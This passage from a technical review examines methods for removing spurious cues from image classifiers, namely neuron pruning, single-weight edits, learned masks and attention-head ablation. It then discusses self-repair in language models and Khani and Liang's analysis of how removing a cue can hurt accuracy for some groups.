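| All 2,048 neurons, trained on balanced backgrounds | 92.3% | 82.9% |

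Removing 95% of the neurons raised worst-group accuracy by 7.5 points. Having fewer inputs isn't enough to produce such a gain, since keeping only 20 principal components (the directions along which the vectors vary most) lowered worst-group accuracy. This comparison is needed because a classifier with fewer inputs also overfits less, which could raise accuracy even if the removed neurons didn't encode backgrounds.

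The random rotation tests whether the background cue lies along single neurons. It mixes the 2,048 neurons into 2,048 new directions without losing information. If the background had no special relation to single neurons, choosing the best new directions should help as much as choosing the best neurons. Choosing directions worked much worse for ResNet-50, and also for RegNetY, a larger convolutional network, when few directions were kept. So in these two networks, some neurons respond more to the background than others.

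Keeping only the highest-scoring neurons lowered accuracy in DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. The scores differed less between neurons, and rotation had little effect. Darbinyan and colleagues conclude that DINOv2's neurons mix bird and background.

An invented example shows how removal can do harm. Neuron A encodes bird + background, where bird is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and background is +1 for water and −1 for land. Neuron B encodes only the background, so a classifier that computes A − B recovers the bird exactly. B is the obvious neuron to remove because it encodes only the background, but removing it leaves the classifier with A alone. For a waterbird over land, A is 0, and no new weight on A can fix this.

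The autoencoder in the table is a linear network that addresses this mixing by splitting the ResNet-50 vector into a part that predicts the bird, a part that predicts the background and a remainder. Training it requires the background label of every image, and the team repeated images from the rare groups until all four groups were equally large. The bird part alone gave a worst-group accuracy of 78.7%. Some of this gain may come from rebalancing the images rather than from the split, and the main results don't include a classifier trained directly on the rebalanced images.

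### Critical neurons

*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) trains a whole ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and argues that a handful of neurons memorise the training images where bird and background don't match. The "neurons" here are channels, the outputs of single convolution filters.

They ranked the neurons once by the size of each neuron's weights and once by the gradient of the loss on one group with respect to those weights. The gradient measures how strongly a small change in the weights would affect that loss. They then set the top one, two or three neurons to zero and measured the change in accuracy. The table gives the size of the change in percentage points for the ranking by weight size.

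| Group | Training images, top 1 / 2 / 3 | Test images, top 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 1.0 / 0.6 / 0.9 | 0.9 / 1.5 / 1.8 |
| Landbird on water | 4.9 / 3.1 / 1.6 | 0.9 / 2.5 / 2.2 |
| Waterbird on land | 3.6 / 7.2 / 10.7 | 1.3 / 0.3 / 0.3 |
| Waterbird on water | 0.4 / 0.2 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.6 / 0.2 |

Zeroing the neurons lowered training accuracy in the two mismatched groups, where the network was already least accurate, and changed it less in the matching groups. With the gradient ranking, the largest drop in a mismatched group was 12.0 points, and the largest change in a matching group was 2.2 points. Test accuracy hardly changed, so this removal doesn't repair the classifier.

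The evidence for memorisation is weak. The largest change in the table, 10.7 points, corresponds to six of the 56 waterbirds on land. For landbirds on water, zeroing three neurons changed test accuracy slightly more than training accuracy, which is the opposite of what we would expect from memorisation. The intact network also classified only 47.8% of the landbirds on water correctly during training, so it can't have memorised most of them.

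You et al. used the finding to build a second stage of training that follows ordinary training. At the start of each epoch (one pass through the training data), they copy the network and set the top 0.01% of the copy's neurons to zero. They then train the full network to represent each image similarly to the pruned copy while still predicting the label. The finished network keeps all its neurons.

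| Network and dataset | Worst group, ordinary training | Gradient ranking | Weight-size ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 64.0% | 77.3% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50, CelebA | 47.0% | 57.8% | 55.6% |
| ViT-Small, Waterbirds | 52.7% | 69.6% | 76.5% |
| ViT-Small, CelebA | 47.2% | 56.7% | 52.8% |

Pruning may contribute little to these large gains. The team varied the pruned share from 0.01% to 10% but did not report a run with two unpruned copies. Other choices had large effects. The gain on Waterbirds fell from 16.9 to 7.3 points when the team replaced the squared-error loss with the usual cross-entropy loss, and to 1.9 points when the second stage started at epoch 30 instead of 40. The method updates the weights without group labels, but the team needed those labels to pick the best epoch by worst-group accuracy on validation images.

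### Editing a single weight

In *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) change one weight in the final layer. They treat the spurious cue as a hidden class within the real classes and look for the connection that matters most to it.

1. Copy the trained network and give the copy a new final layer that predicts the cue, such as water or land. Train only this layer.
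2. Score every connection in the new layer. The score is high if the connection has large activations and gradients for the cue, and if its activations are concentrated on few classes.
3. Change the weight of the corresponding connection in the original network.

If w is the chosen weight and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squares of all weights leading to the same class, the full edit replaces w with

f(w) = −(‖w‖² − w² + 1) / w

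This value makes the class's new decision boundary perpendicular to the old one. A partial edit of strength r, between 0 and 1, uses r·f(w) + (1 − r)·w.

The formula can reverse a weight as well as remove it. Suppose w is 0.5 and ‖w‖² is 1. The full edit changes w to −3.5, which is seven times as large with the opposite sign. At r = 0.13, the strength that worked best on Waterbirds, the weight becomes −0.02, close to simple removal. At r = 0.65, the best strength on CelebA, it becomes −2.1, so the feature counts strongly in the opposite direction. This may cancel gender information that reaches the final layer through many other neurons, which could explain how editing one weight can offset a cue that many neurons carry.

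Hakemi and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 93.2% for a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, compared with 75.3% for ordinary training. On CelebA, they report 84.9%, compared with 48.8% for ordinary training. These gains are larger than those COAR-Edit achieved by removing filters from the same type of network.

As with COAR-Edit, part of the gain could come from a shifted decision threshold. The inputs to ResNet-50's final layer are never negative, so lowering one of a class's weights lowers that class's score on almost every image. The paper reports worst-group and average accuracy but not accuracy on the other groups before and after the edit, and it includes no control that only shifts the threshold.

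The edit can also fail when classes share features. The team tested it on a network that separates even from odd digits, trying to make the network forget one digit at a time. This worked for every digit except 3, probably because 3 shares most of its features with 8.

The method needs images labelled with the cue, although the paper's comparison lists it as needing no group labels. For CelebA, the team used all 202,599 images, including those meant for testing. The labels only help to locate the weight, so their effect on the results is probably small. Choosing r also requires knowing the accuracy of each group, because the rule is to stop when another group becomes the worst one.

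### Learning which parts to keep

The methods so far rank components by a formula. One can also learn the selection by gradient descent while the trained weights stay frozen. Nahon, De Moura Matos and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing surgeon*, attach a gate to every weight, with a trainable parameter m. The gate multiplies the weight by 1 if m is zero or positive, and otherwise by

2 / (1 + exp(−m/τ))

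The temperature τ starts at 1 and falls during training. For m = −1, the gate is 0.54 at τ = 1 and about 0.0001 at τ = 0.1, so a weight with a negative m gradually disappears. The remaining weights keep their original values and form a subnetwork.

A second small classifier tries to predict the cue from the network's final representation. The gates are trained to minimise

classification error + γ · I(cue, predicted cue)

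Here I is the mutual information, which measures how much information the prediction gives about the true cue and is zero if it gives none. The constant γ sets the balance between the two aims.

Debiasing Surgeon learns its gates from a balanced training set in which cue and label are unrelated. Anyone who has such data avoids the main difficulty, because they could also retrain the classifier on it. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues, 2026) introduces BISE, which learns its gates from the original biased data instead. These gates remove whole filters or neurons, and BISE gives more weight to images where cue and label disagree. With ten classes and 99% matching images, a mismatched image counts 90 times as much as the average image, and a matching image counts about a tenth as much as the average.

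Both teams tested classifiers on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds. Each digit usually has its own colour in training and a random colour in the test. The table gives test accuracy before and after the edit.

| Training images with the usual colour | Debiasing Surgeon | BISE | BISE, then retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 88.5% → 97.8% | 88.9% → 96.1% | 98.1% |
| 99.5% | 74.2% → 97.3% | 75.1% → 92.2% | 96.3% |
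| 99.7% | 46.0% → 89.4% | 66.1% → 90.8% | 95.9% |
| 99.9% | 10.0% → 22.3% | 10.0% → 15.7% | 60.5% |

A shifted threshold can't explain these gains, because every digit is equally common and has its own colour. Removing random filters or those with the smallest weights never did better than leaving the network intact, so the choice of filters matters.

Removal fails when 99.9% of the training images match. The original network performs at chance, so it has hardly learned the shapes of the digits, and a mask has little to uncover. Nahon and colleagues found the same pattern early in training. When 99% of the images match, a network learns the colours first, and masks extracted during the first epoch are useless. After ten epochs a mask reached 46.4%, well below the 97.8% for the fully trained network.

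On CelebA, Debiasing Surgeon raised accuracy from 80.4% to 87.1%, and BISE raised it from 76.5% to 89.7%. These are average accuracies on test data without the correlation, so they aren't comparable with the worst-group results for the single-weight edit. BISE also corrects for the small number of blond people in the training set, which may account for part of its gain. It removes about two thirds of the network's parameters, far more than the edits in the CLIP experiments removed.

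### How much of the cue does a mask remove?

De Moura Matos and colleagues tested whether colour information was still present after BISE. They trained a new probe on the final representation, using images in which colour and digit were unrelated. The probe identified the colour with 97.6% accuracy in the original network and 82.1% in the pruned one. The pruned classifier was much better at reading digits on unusual colours, even though most colour information was still available.

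Debiasing Surgeon seems to remove more. The accuracy of its cue classifier fell from 98.5% to 15.7%, where guessing gives 10%. But the gates were trained to make this classifier fail, so a newly trained probe might recover more of the cue. The two figures also come from different masks and training sets, so they don't show which method removes more of it.

BISE's mask seems to improve accuracy mainly by keeping filters that help on mismatched images, whether or not it erases the colour information. The pruned network reached 96.1% with the full method, 96.0% without the mutual-information term, and only 91.1% without the extra weight on mismatched images.

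Suppressing the cue more strongly can destroy useful information. On a version of the digits with two background colours, Debiasing Surgeon lowered average accuracy from 58.9% to 36.4%. Accuracy rose from 7.7% to 35.9% on images where neither colour matched, but fell from 100% to 34.6% on images where both matched. The groups became almost equal because the network did poorly on all of them. BISE had a smaller effect, raising average accuracy from 58.2% to 60.3%.

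### Why a mask learned from biased data keeps the cue

When De Moura Matos and colleagues ran Debiasing Surgeon on the biased digits instead of a balanced set, accuracy fell from 88.9% to 80.6%. Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning*, explain such failures with a simple model. An image has one true feature, which always agrees with the label, and D spurious features, each of which agrees with it with probability p. A linear classifier has already been trained on them. Let π₀ be the probability that the mask keeps the true feature, πᵢ the probability that it keeps spurious feature i, and αᵢ the weight of that feature relative to the true one. The training error is then at most

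2 · exp( −2·(π₀ + (2p − 1)·Σ αᵢπᵢ)² / (4·Σ αᵢ² + 1) )

A larger πᵢ makes this bound smaller whenever p is above one half, so training favours masks that keep the spurious features. In a test set where p is one half, the factor 2p − 1 is zero, so keeping these features brings no benefit. Adding enough mismatched images to the training data has the same effect. This argument concerns only an upper bound on the error, but it fits the experiments. On coloured digits with 0.5% mismatched images, an earlier pruning method without rebalancing reached 61.0%, slightly below the 62.4% of ordinary training.

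### Retraining after pruning

Park and colleagues therefore look for mismatched images before learning a mask. Their method, DCWP, first trains a separate network with a loss that emphasises easy examples, so that the network relies heavily on the cue. DCWP uses the images this network misclassifies as a proxy for the mismatched groups, so nobody has to label the cue. It then learns a mask with these images repeated many times, and also trains the mask to bring images of the same class closer together in the network's representation. Finally, it retrains the remaining weights.

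On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 47.0% with ordinary training, 67.9% with retraining on the repeated images, and 79.3% with the full method, which adds pruning. Retraining therefore accounts for almost two thirds of the gain, and pruning for the rest. Average accuracy fell from 97.8% to 95.9% with retraining alone and to 94.5% with the full method. On coloured digits with 1% mismatched images, accuracy was 79.3% with retraining alone and 88.0% with the full method.

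Retraining also makes BISE work where masks alone fail. One BISE test uses small photographs from ten classes, and each class usually appears with its own type of image corruption, such as fog or blur.

| Training images with the usual damage | Original | BISE | BISE, then retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 47.2% | 55.4% | 57.2% |
| 98% | 33.4% | 42.8% | 50.5% |
| 99% | 26.9% | 23.1% | 42.4% |
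| 99.5% | 22.0% | 21.9% | 34.2% |

When 95% of the images match, the mask provides most of the improvement. When 99% or more match, it provides none, and the improvement appears only after retraining. A mask can only select among features the network has already learned, while retraining can create better ones from the same few mismatched images. The results don't include the same retraining without a mask, so they can't show whether pruning first made a difference.

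BISE needs a cue label for every training image, and its best results also depend on using a balanced validation set to choose the mask. When the cue labels were replaced with the predictions of a network trained for a single epoch, which mostly follow the cue, accuracy on CelebA was 87.5%, only about 2 points lower than with the true cue labels.

### Comparison with retraining the last layer

If a trained network already contains good features for the bird, retraining its final layer may be enough. Kirichenko and colleagues showed in 2022 that this works well with a small balanced dataset. Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), removes no components and leaves all earlier layers frozen.

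Darbinyan and colleagues tested two approaches on the same network and features, so the results are directly comparable. Keeping the 100 best neurons gave a worst-group accuracy of 67.7%, while keeping all the neurons and training the classifier on balanced backgrounds gave 82.9%. For the second result, they trained the classifier on some images from the test set and evaluated it on others. The background information left in the vector did little harm once the background no longer predicted the class in the training data.

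The next table gives worst-group accuracy before and after each method for networks trained fully on the biased data. The figures for DFR and ExMap come from the comparison by Hakemi and colleagues. ExMap is a more recent addition to DFR that estimates the groups by clustering heatmaps of the pixels that influenced each prediction.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Group information |
|---|---|---|---|
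| DFR | 75.3% → 92.9% | 48.8% → 88.3% | Group labels on validation images |
| DFR with ExMap | 75.3% → 92.5% | 48.8% → 84.4% | Groups guessed from heatmaps |
| Single-weight edit | 75.3% → 93.2% | 48.8% → 84.9% | Cue labels, and group accuracies to set the strength |
| Training against a pruned copy | 64.0% → 80.9% | 47.0% → 57.8% | Group labels on validation images |
| DCWP | not reported | 47.0% → 79.3% | Groups guessed from a biased network's errors |

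DFR matched the single-weight edit on Waterbirds and beat it by 3.4 points on CelebA. The edit did better on MetaShift, a set of cat and dog images in which the two animals have different backgrounds in training and the test images all show shelves. It reached 78.3%, compared with 72.8% for DFR and 62.1% for ordinary training. DFR's result varied by 3.8 points between runs, which makes the edit's lead over DFR less certain.

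Small differences in accuracy between papers mean little, because the same method can score very differently in different comparisons. JTT, which Yeo and colleagues combined with head edits in CLIP, has a worst-group accuracy on CelebA of 88.0% in Hakemi and colleagues' comparison and 76.8% in Park and colleagues'. That 11.2-point gap is about as large as DCWP's gain from pruning.

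## Why can removing a head that reads a spurious cue change nothing?

A head can respond strongly to a spurious cue and still seem to have no influence on the classifier's answers. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi report such a case in chest X-rays. Hospitals often print text, such as a patient identifier or facility code, in the corner of an X-ray. A classifier could learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease, and then make mistakes at hospitals that label their images differently.

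### A head that attends to printed text

Muhumuza and Kalenzi examined all 144 heads of a ViT-B/16 on 200 X-rays from a public COVID-19 collection. They ranked the heads by the largest share of attention that the class token gives to a single image patch. Head 10 of layer 8 (L8H10) ranked first at 34.6%, and the next head reached 12.4%. An even spread would give each patch 0.5%.

They then divided the head's average attention to the nine patches in the top left corner by its average attention to the 36 central patches, where the lungs are. They counted an image as affected if this ratio was above 2, which was true of 123 images (62%). The same head's ratio was also above 2 on 79% of 200 X-rays from a second collection. Two other vision transformers had a similar head.

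The 34.6% figure makes the head look more specialised than it is, because it matches the value for the first X-ray examined. The reported averages imply that, on affected images, the nine corner patches together receive about 15% of the head's attention, compared with 4.6% if attention were spread evenly.

To test what attracts the head, they used inpainting to replace the text in the corner with realistic tissue texture. Attention to the corner fell in 158 of the 200 images. Attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 on affected images and hardly changed on the others (0.99). The text, or the contrast it creates, therefore drives the head's attention.

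Finally, they removed head L8H10 from a vision transformer fine-tuned to sort X-rays into five diagnostic classes. They then repeated the experiment with L8H10 and two other heads removed.

| Heads removed | Changed predictions, affected images | Changed predictions, other images | p-value for the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| L8H10 | 4.9% | 5.2% | 0.340 |
| L8H10, L7H2 and L9H3 | 9.8% | 11.7% | 0.532 |

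In a second classifier, trained to detect pneumonia, removing L8H10 changed one of 200 predictions. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the network stores the cue redundantly, in more components than they could identify.

### Does this show redundancy?

The inpainting test measured the head's attention, but the paper doesn't report whether inpainting changed any diagnosis. If it changed none, the classifier doesn't use the text to make diagnoses, so there is no spurious correlation for removing heads to correct.

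That is quite possible. Muhumuza and Kalenzi found L8H10 in a model trained on ImageNet-21k, a general image collection, so the head responded to printed text without any training on diagnoses. They then removed it from two classifiers that other people had fine-tuned on other X-ray collections, where the text may look different. When they fine-tuned the original model themselves, 121 of the 123 affected images still met the criterion, but they report no such check for the two classifiers.

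The three-head test adds little because the paper presents no evidence that L7H2 or L9H3 responds to the text. Muhumuza and Kalenzi chose these two heads because their attention is focused, but neither gives more than about 9% of its attention to any one patch, and both attend mostly to nearby patches.

The sample is also small, as the 4.9% and 5.2% correspond to six and four images. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 6 percentage points in either direction, so removal may well affect images with corner text more often. A changed prediction can be a correction or a new error, so the results don't show whether accuracy improved.

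Muhumuza and Kalenzi take the rise from 5% to 10% as a sign that the removal had a real effect. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, show why such a rise may be weak evidence of what the heads do. They studied MambaVision, an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which pass information between patches differently. They compared mean-ablating a block with a control change of the same size at the same place, with its coordinates shuffled so that it no longer matched what the block had computed. In the smallest model, ablating a block lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.34 points on average, and the shuffled change lowered it by 0.35. In DeiT-Small, a plain vision transformer, the two effects differed by up to 8.7 points in a single layer, so the control can detect blocks whose content matters. A similar control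 for the X-ray heads would show whether the changed predictions come from losing the heads' information or just from disturbing the network.

Kousar and Zia also use an equivalence test, which supports a claim of no effect better than a large p-value does. They treat differences of up to 0.1 points as negligible and check that the whole confidence interval falls within that limit. They used 50,000 images. The X-ray study had only 200, so it could rule out only large differences.

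### Three explanations for the same result

Removing a head may leave the answer unchanged because the classifier doesn't use the head, because another head carries the same cue, or because later layers compensate. In an invented example, a classifier answers "pneumonia" when its total score is positive. The image shows a healthy patient, so a positive score gives the wrong answer. Head A attends to text in the corner of the image, and head B is in a later layer.

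- **Unused:** neither head affects the score, and the rest of the network contributes +0.3 because of some other mistake.
- **Redundant:** A and B each contribute +0.6, and everything else contributes −0.5.
- **Compensating:** A contributes +0.6 and B only +0.1, but B rises to +0.6 when A is missing. Everything else contributes −0.5.

| | Intact | A removed | A and B removed | A removed, B held at its original output |
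|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Redundant | +0.7 | +0.1 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Compensating | +0.2 | +0.1 | −0.5 | −0.4 |

Removing A alone never changes the answer, but in the redundant case it lowers the score by 0.6, which someone who only counts changed predictions would miss. Removing both heads shows whether they matter, and removing A while holding B at its original output distinguishes compensation from redundancy.

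The X-ray experiment should start by inpainting the text and measuring how much the diagnosis scores change. If the scores stay the same, the classifier doesn't use the text. If they change, one can remove L8H10 and inpaint again. A much smaller change than before would mean that L8H10 carries most of the cue, while an equally large one would mean that the cue still reaches the output by other routes. Repeating the removal with later components held at their original outputs would then test whether those components compensate for it. Images whose text suggests the wrong diagnosis would be best, because accuracy on them would show whether the removal helps.

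### Heads that attend to a cue but aren't needed

A head that attends to a cue may add very little to the residual stream, or add something that later layers ignore.

Other transformers also contain heads with clear attention patterns that can be removed with little effect. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of a transformer for tables of data, reports two heads in the first layer with equally concentrated attention. Removing one had the largest effect of any head in the network, and removing the other had almost none. Kadem and Zheng also report in their review that some heads with clear, interpretable attention patterns were dispensable and some with obscure patterns were critical.

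### Heads that carry the same information

*Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports that vision transformers keep high accuracy on ImageNet with 30% to 50% of their heads removed. Removing any one head should therefore have little effect in most cases, whatever that head encodes.

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) measured redundancy more directly in models that answer questions about images, using heads that favour the answer expected from general knowledge over the one shown in the picture. In Qwen-VL 7B, the experimenters removed 21 such heads together and recorded which answers changed. For 85.5% of these answers, removing any single head did not change the answer. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was only 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. Redundancy therefore varies a lot between models, and one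 can't assume it for the X-ray classifiers. Even where the answer stayed the same, removing a single head lowered the score margin.

Removing many components at random, as COAR does, can expose this kind of redundancy. *Beyond Head Importance* (2026) uses this approach for video transformers with 384 heads. Each of 3,000 trials removes a random quarter of the heads, and a head's importance is the average loss over the roughly 750 trials that remove it.

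### Self-repair in language models

Removing a head that reads a spurious cue can change nothing because other heads already read the same cue. It can also trigger self-repair, in which later components change their output to compensate for the removal. Most of the evidence comes from language models.

The best-known case is the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, where three heads copy the right name to the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three, and the right name's lead over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The combined direct contribution of eight backup heads had risen from 0.57 to 1.68. When the team removed the three heads again but held the backups at their original outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57. This is good evidence that the backups' response helps preserve the right name's lead.

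McGrath and colleagues saw a similar response when they removed whole attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter model. When they removed layers in the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the leading answer's lost score. Part of the recovery came from another attention layer, which contributed more. The rest came from MLP layers, which normally lower that score and now lowered it less.

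Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary text in several families of models. They define

self-repair = change in the correct answer's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. In experiments, self-repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one word to the next. It sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

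They identified two mechanisms:

- **Normalisation:** Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream vector. The final normalisation then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains. As a rough estimate, this makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect.
- **Less erasure:** Some neurons partly cancel what an earlier head adds. If a head contributes 1.0 and such a neuron responds with −0.7, removing the head also removes the cancellation, and the score falls by only 0.3.

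Attention heads can cancel the effects of earlier heads too. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in the name-completion task to two heads that normally lower the model's score for the right name.

Normalisation affects an image classifier's scores more than its predictions. It rescales all the class scores by roughly the same factor, so it can restore a score without restoring the original ranking of the classes.

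### Backups or counterweights?

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the components that seem to compensate for a removal are "counterweights", which already oppose the removed component in the intact model. In their account, removing that component releases this opposition, and the network has no repair process that switches on afterward.

They tested this with the gradual replacement described earlier, applied to an important neuron while language models judged statements true or false. If λ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 for no signal and −1 for the signal of the opposite answer, a later component's contribution to the right answer is approximately

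E(λ) = own + γ·λ

where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the neuron and γ is a fixed slope. A counterweight has a negative γ, so its contribution rises steadily as the signal weakens. A backup that switches on only after a loss would show a flat line and then a jump. Of the 68 components with a reliable slope, 52 were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the responses at two others well.

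The evidence covers one true/false task in four models and a smaller test on GPT-2. In the GPT-2 test, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the formula, and all seven were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues chose components that write words related to truth or falsity, so counterweights may make up a different share of all components.

The two accounts suggest different ways to search for compensating heads. If these heads are already active, one can look for them in the intact network. Gong and colleagues prove that this can't work for a completely dormant backup, because it looks the same as an irrelevant head until the main heads are gone. They therefore measure the effect of removing each candidate with the main heads present and again with them removed, and rank the candidates by how much the effect increases. On the name-completion task, a randomly chosen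 backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best ranking based on the intact model. For the X-ray classifier, this method would mean testing the other 143 heads with L8H10 in place and again without it.

### Is there self-repair in vision transformers?

There seems to be no direct evidence that heads in a vision transformer compensate for a removed head that reads a spurious cue. Such evidence would require measuring how later components respond, or preventing them from responding, as Gong and colleagues did in GPT-2.

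Indirect evidence suggests that a model's remaining components can compensate for a removed one. Gandelsman and colleagues inferred such self-repair from ablating neurons in CLIP. When Kousar and Zia removed all six attention blocks from the smallest MambaVision model, accuracy fell by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the losses from removing each block alone. Shuffled changes of the same size, aligned with each other in the same way, lowered accuracy by 7.8 points, so the blocks' content explains much of the extra loss.

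Redundancy could produce this pattern without any self-repair, since each block might be dispensable only while the others remain. Kousar and Zia didn't measure how the remaining blocks responded. They also removed whole blocks from a hybrid network, and removed only one block at a time from the two ordinary transformers in their study.

### Why editing the final sum can't trigger self-repair

A later component can compensate for a removed head only if its input changes. An edit to CLIP's final sum comes after every layer has run, so no layer can compensate for it.

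The experiments that removed location heads from CLIP and the ablation in Locate-Then-Correct used this kind of edit, so self-repair can't have hidden a head's effect there. If such an edit changes no answers, either the head's direct contribution barely distinguishes the classes, or the other terms outweigh it. The head may still affect the output through later layers.

Rushing and Nanda's formula estimates self-repair as the difference between the effects of the two kinds of edit on the same head. If editing the final sum lowers a class score by 0.5 and editing the forward pass lowers it by 0.2, later layers have made up 0.3. But a forward edit also removes information that later heads need, which lowers the score and can offset the compensation. Equal results therefore don't rule out self-repair. Checking whether the later heads responded requires holding them at their original outputs.

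## What is lost when components are removed?

A spurious cue usually points to the right answer. In the Waterbirds training set, a classifier that looked only at the background would classify 95% of the birds correctly. Removing the components that carry background information removes evidence for the correct label in all of those images, and the classifier will misclassify some where the evidence from the bird itself is weak.

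When Gandelsman and colleagues removed the location heads from CLIP ViT-B/16, average accuracy rose by 7 points on a test set where half the birds have the wrong background. But if the same group accuracies are weighted by each group's share of the training data, the average falls from 91.6% to 89.7%. Whether the edit improves average accuracy therefore depends on how often backgrounds match the birds in the images the model is used on.

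Other losses don't appear in the benchmark's groups. Removing a component can damage tasks that need the information it carried. For example, removing CLIP's text heads took away much of its ability to read. Some heads that carry bias are also among the most useful for accuracy. A classifier that has lost one cue may depend more on another.

### Why removing a redundant cue can raise the error

Removing a cue can be harmful even if the cue adds no information beyond the features that define the label. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that this can happen even in linear regression without noise, by comparing a model trained with the cue as an input to one trained without it.

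Suppose two features determine both the target, y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, and the cue, s = z₁ + αz₂. The only training example has z = (1, 0), s = 1 and y = 2. Many sets of weights fit it perfectly. Khani and Liang assume that training finds the set with the smallest sum of squares, as gradient descent tends to do in such models.

Without the cue, the weights on z₁ and z₂ are 2 and 0. With the cue, training can split the work between z₁ and s, giving each a weight of 1, which reduces the sum of squares from 4 to 2. Replacing s by its definition turns this model's prediction into

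ŷ = z₁ + s = 2z₁ + αz₂

The training example contains no information about z₂. The model without the cue gives z₂ a weight of 0, while the model with the cue gives it a weight of α. The true weight is 2, so removing the cue raises the error if α is between 0 and 4 and lowers it if α is outside that range.

With a third feature, removal can help one group and hurt another. Let y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃ and s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, and let the only training example be z = (1, 0, 0).

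| New example | True y | Predicted with the cue | Predicted without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| z = (1, 1, 0) | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| z = (1, 0, 1) | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Removing the cue hurts groups that vary mainly in z₂ and helps those that vary mainly in z₃. (The paper's sentence about this example has the two groups the wrong way round, as its own weights show.)

### Why balanced data doesn't prevent this

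A common remedy is to collect data in which the cue and the label are independent. Khani and Liang show that a model may still use the cue, because its weight depends on the other features too. If the training examples have perpendicular feature vectors zᵢ, their formula for this weight reduces to

w = Σ (sᵢyᵢ / ‖zᵢ‖²) / (1 + Σ (sᵢ² / ‖zᵢ‖²))

In an invented set of four examples, each combination of cue s = ±1 and target y = ±1 appears once. If every vector has the same length, the terms in the first sum cancel and w is 0. But if ‖zᵢ‖² is 2 where cue and target agree and 4 where they disagree, the first sum is 0.5, the second is 1.5, and w is 0.2. Fitting a short vector takes large weights, so the model can reduce its weights more by using the cue on the examples where it agrees with the target.

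Khani and Liang prove that, whenever s and y aren't proportional, one can choose the other features so that removal raises the error on one test set and lowers it on another, with s and y unchanged. The result covers balanced data too, but it doesn't show how often this happens. In an experiment with pairs of handwritten digits, the difference between the models with and without removal shrank as the training set grew, because more data left fewer directions undetermined.

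### Where the weight goes

If a model has two cues, removing one can increase its reliance on the other. For example, suppose the target is still y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃, the training example is still (1, 0, 0), and the cues are s₁ = z₁ − 3z₂ and s₂ = z₁ − 3z₃.

| Inputs to the model | Weight on s₁ | Weight on s₂ | Implied weight on z₂ | Implied weight on z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z, s₁ and s₂ | 2/3 | 2/3 | −2 | −2 |
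| z and s₁ | 1 | none | −3 | 0 |
| z only | none | none | 0 | 0 |

Removing s₂ improves the implied weight on z₃ but moves the implied weight on z₂ further from its true value. Someone who measured only the error caused by s₂ would count the removal as a success.

Both models in this argument are trained from scratch on different inputs. Ablating a head in CLIP, by contrast, leaves all other weights unchanged, so the model cannot learn to rely on another cue. That can happen when the network is retrained after the removal, as in DCWP, or when a new classifier is fitted to the remaining neurons, as Darbinyan and colleagues did.

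### Lipstick and earrings

Khani and Liang also trained small neural networks on 1,000 labelled photographs from CelebA to predict whether a celebrity is wearing lipstick. The spurious cue was whether the celebrity is wearing earrings. They averaged the results over 50 runs.

| Group | Share of images | Trained with the earrings label | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
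| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| All images | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Accuracy rises by 26 points on the worst group but falls by 11 on people wearing both, and average accuracy falls by one point because the two matching groups make up two thirds of the images. The network without the earrings label still receives the photograph, in which earrings are often visible, so the experiment removes the explicit input but not all information about the cue.

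Removing a second cue, hair colour, from the input while keeping the earrings label lowered accuracy from 37.0% to 33.3% on people with earrings only. Khani and Liang also measured how often the network stays correct whichever value of the earrings label it receives. This rate fell from 68.5% to 66.7%, while ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. The network relied more on earrings, as the theory predicts, but the shift was small.

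Part of the lost average accuracy can be recovered. The team used the network that takes the earrings label as an input to label 50,000 more photographs, then trained a network without that input on them. The new network reached 83.2% accuracy on average and 58.7% on people with earrings only, so it kept nearly all of the gain in that group.

### Several shortcuts at once

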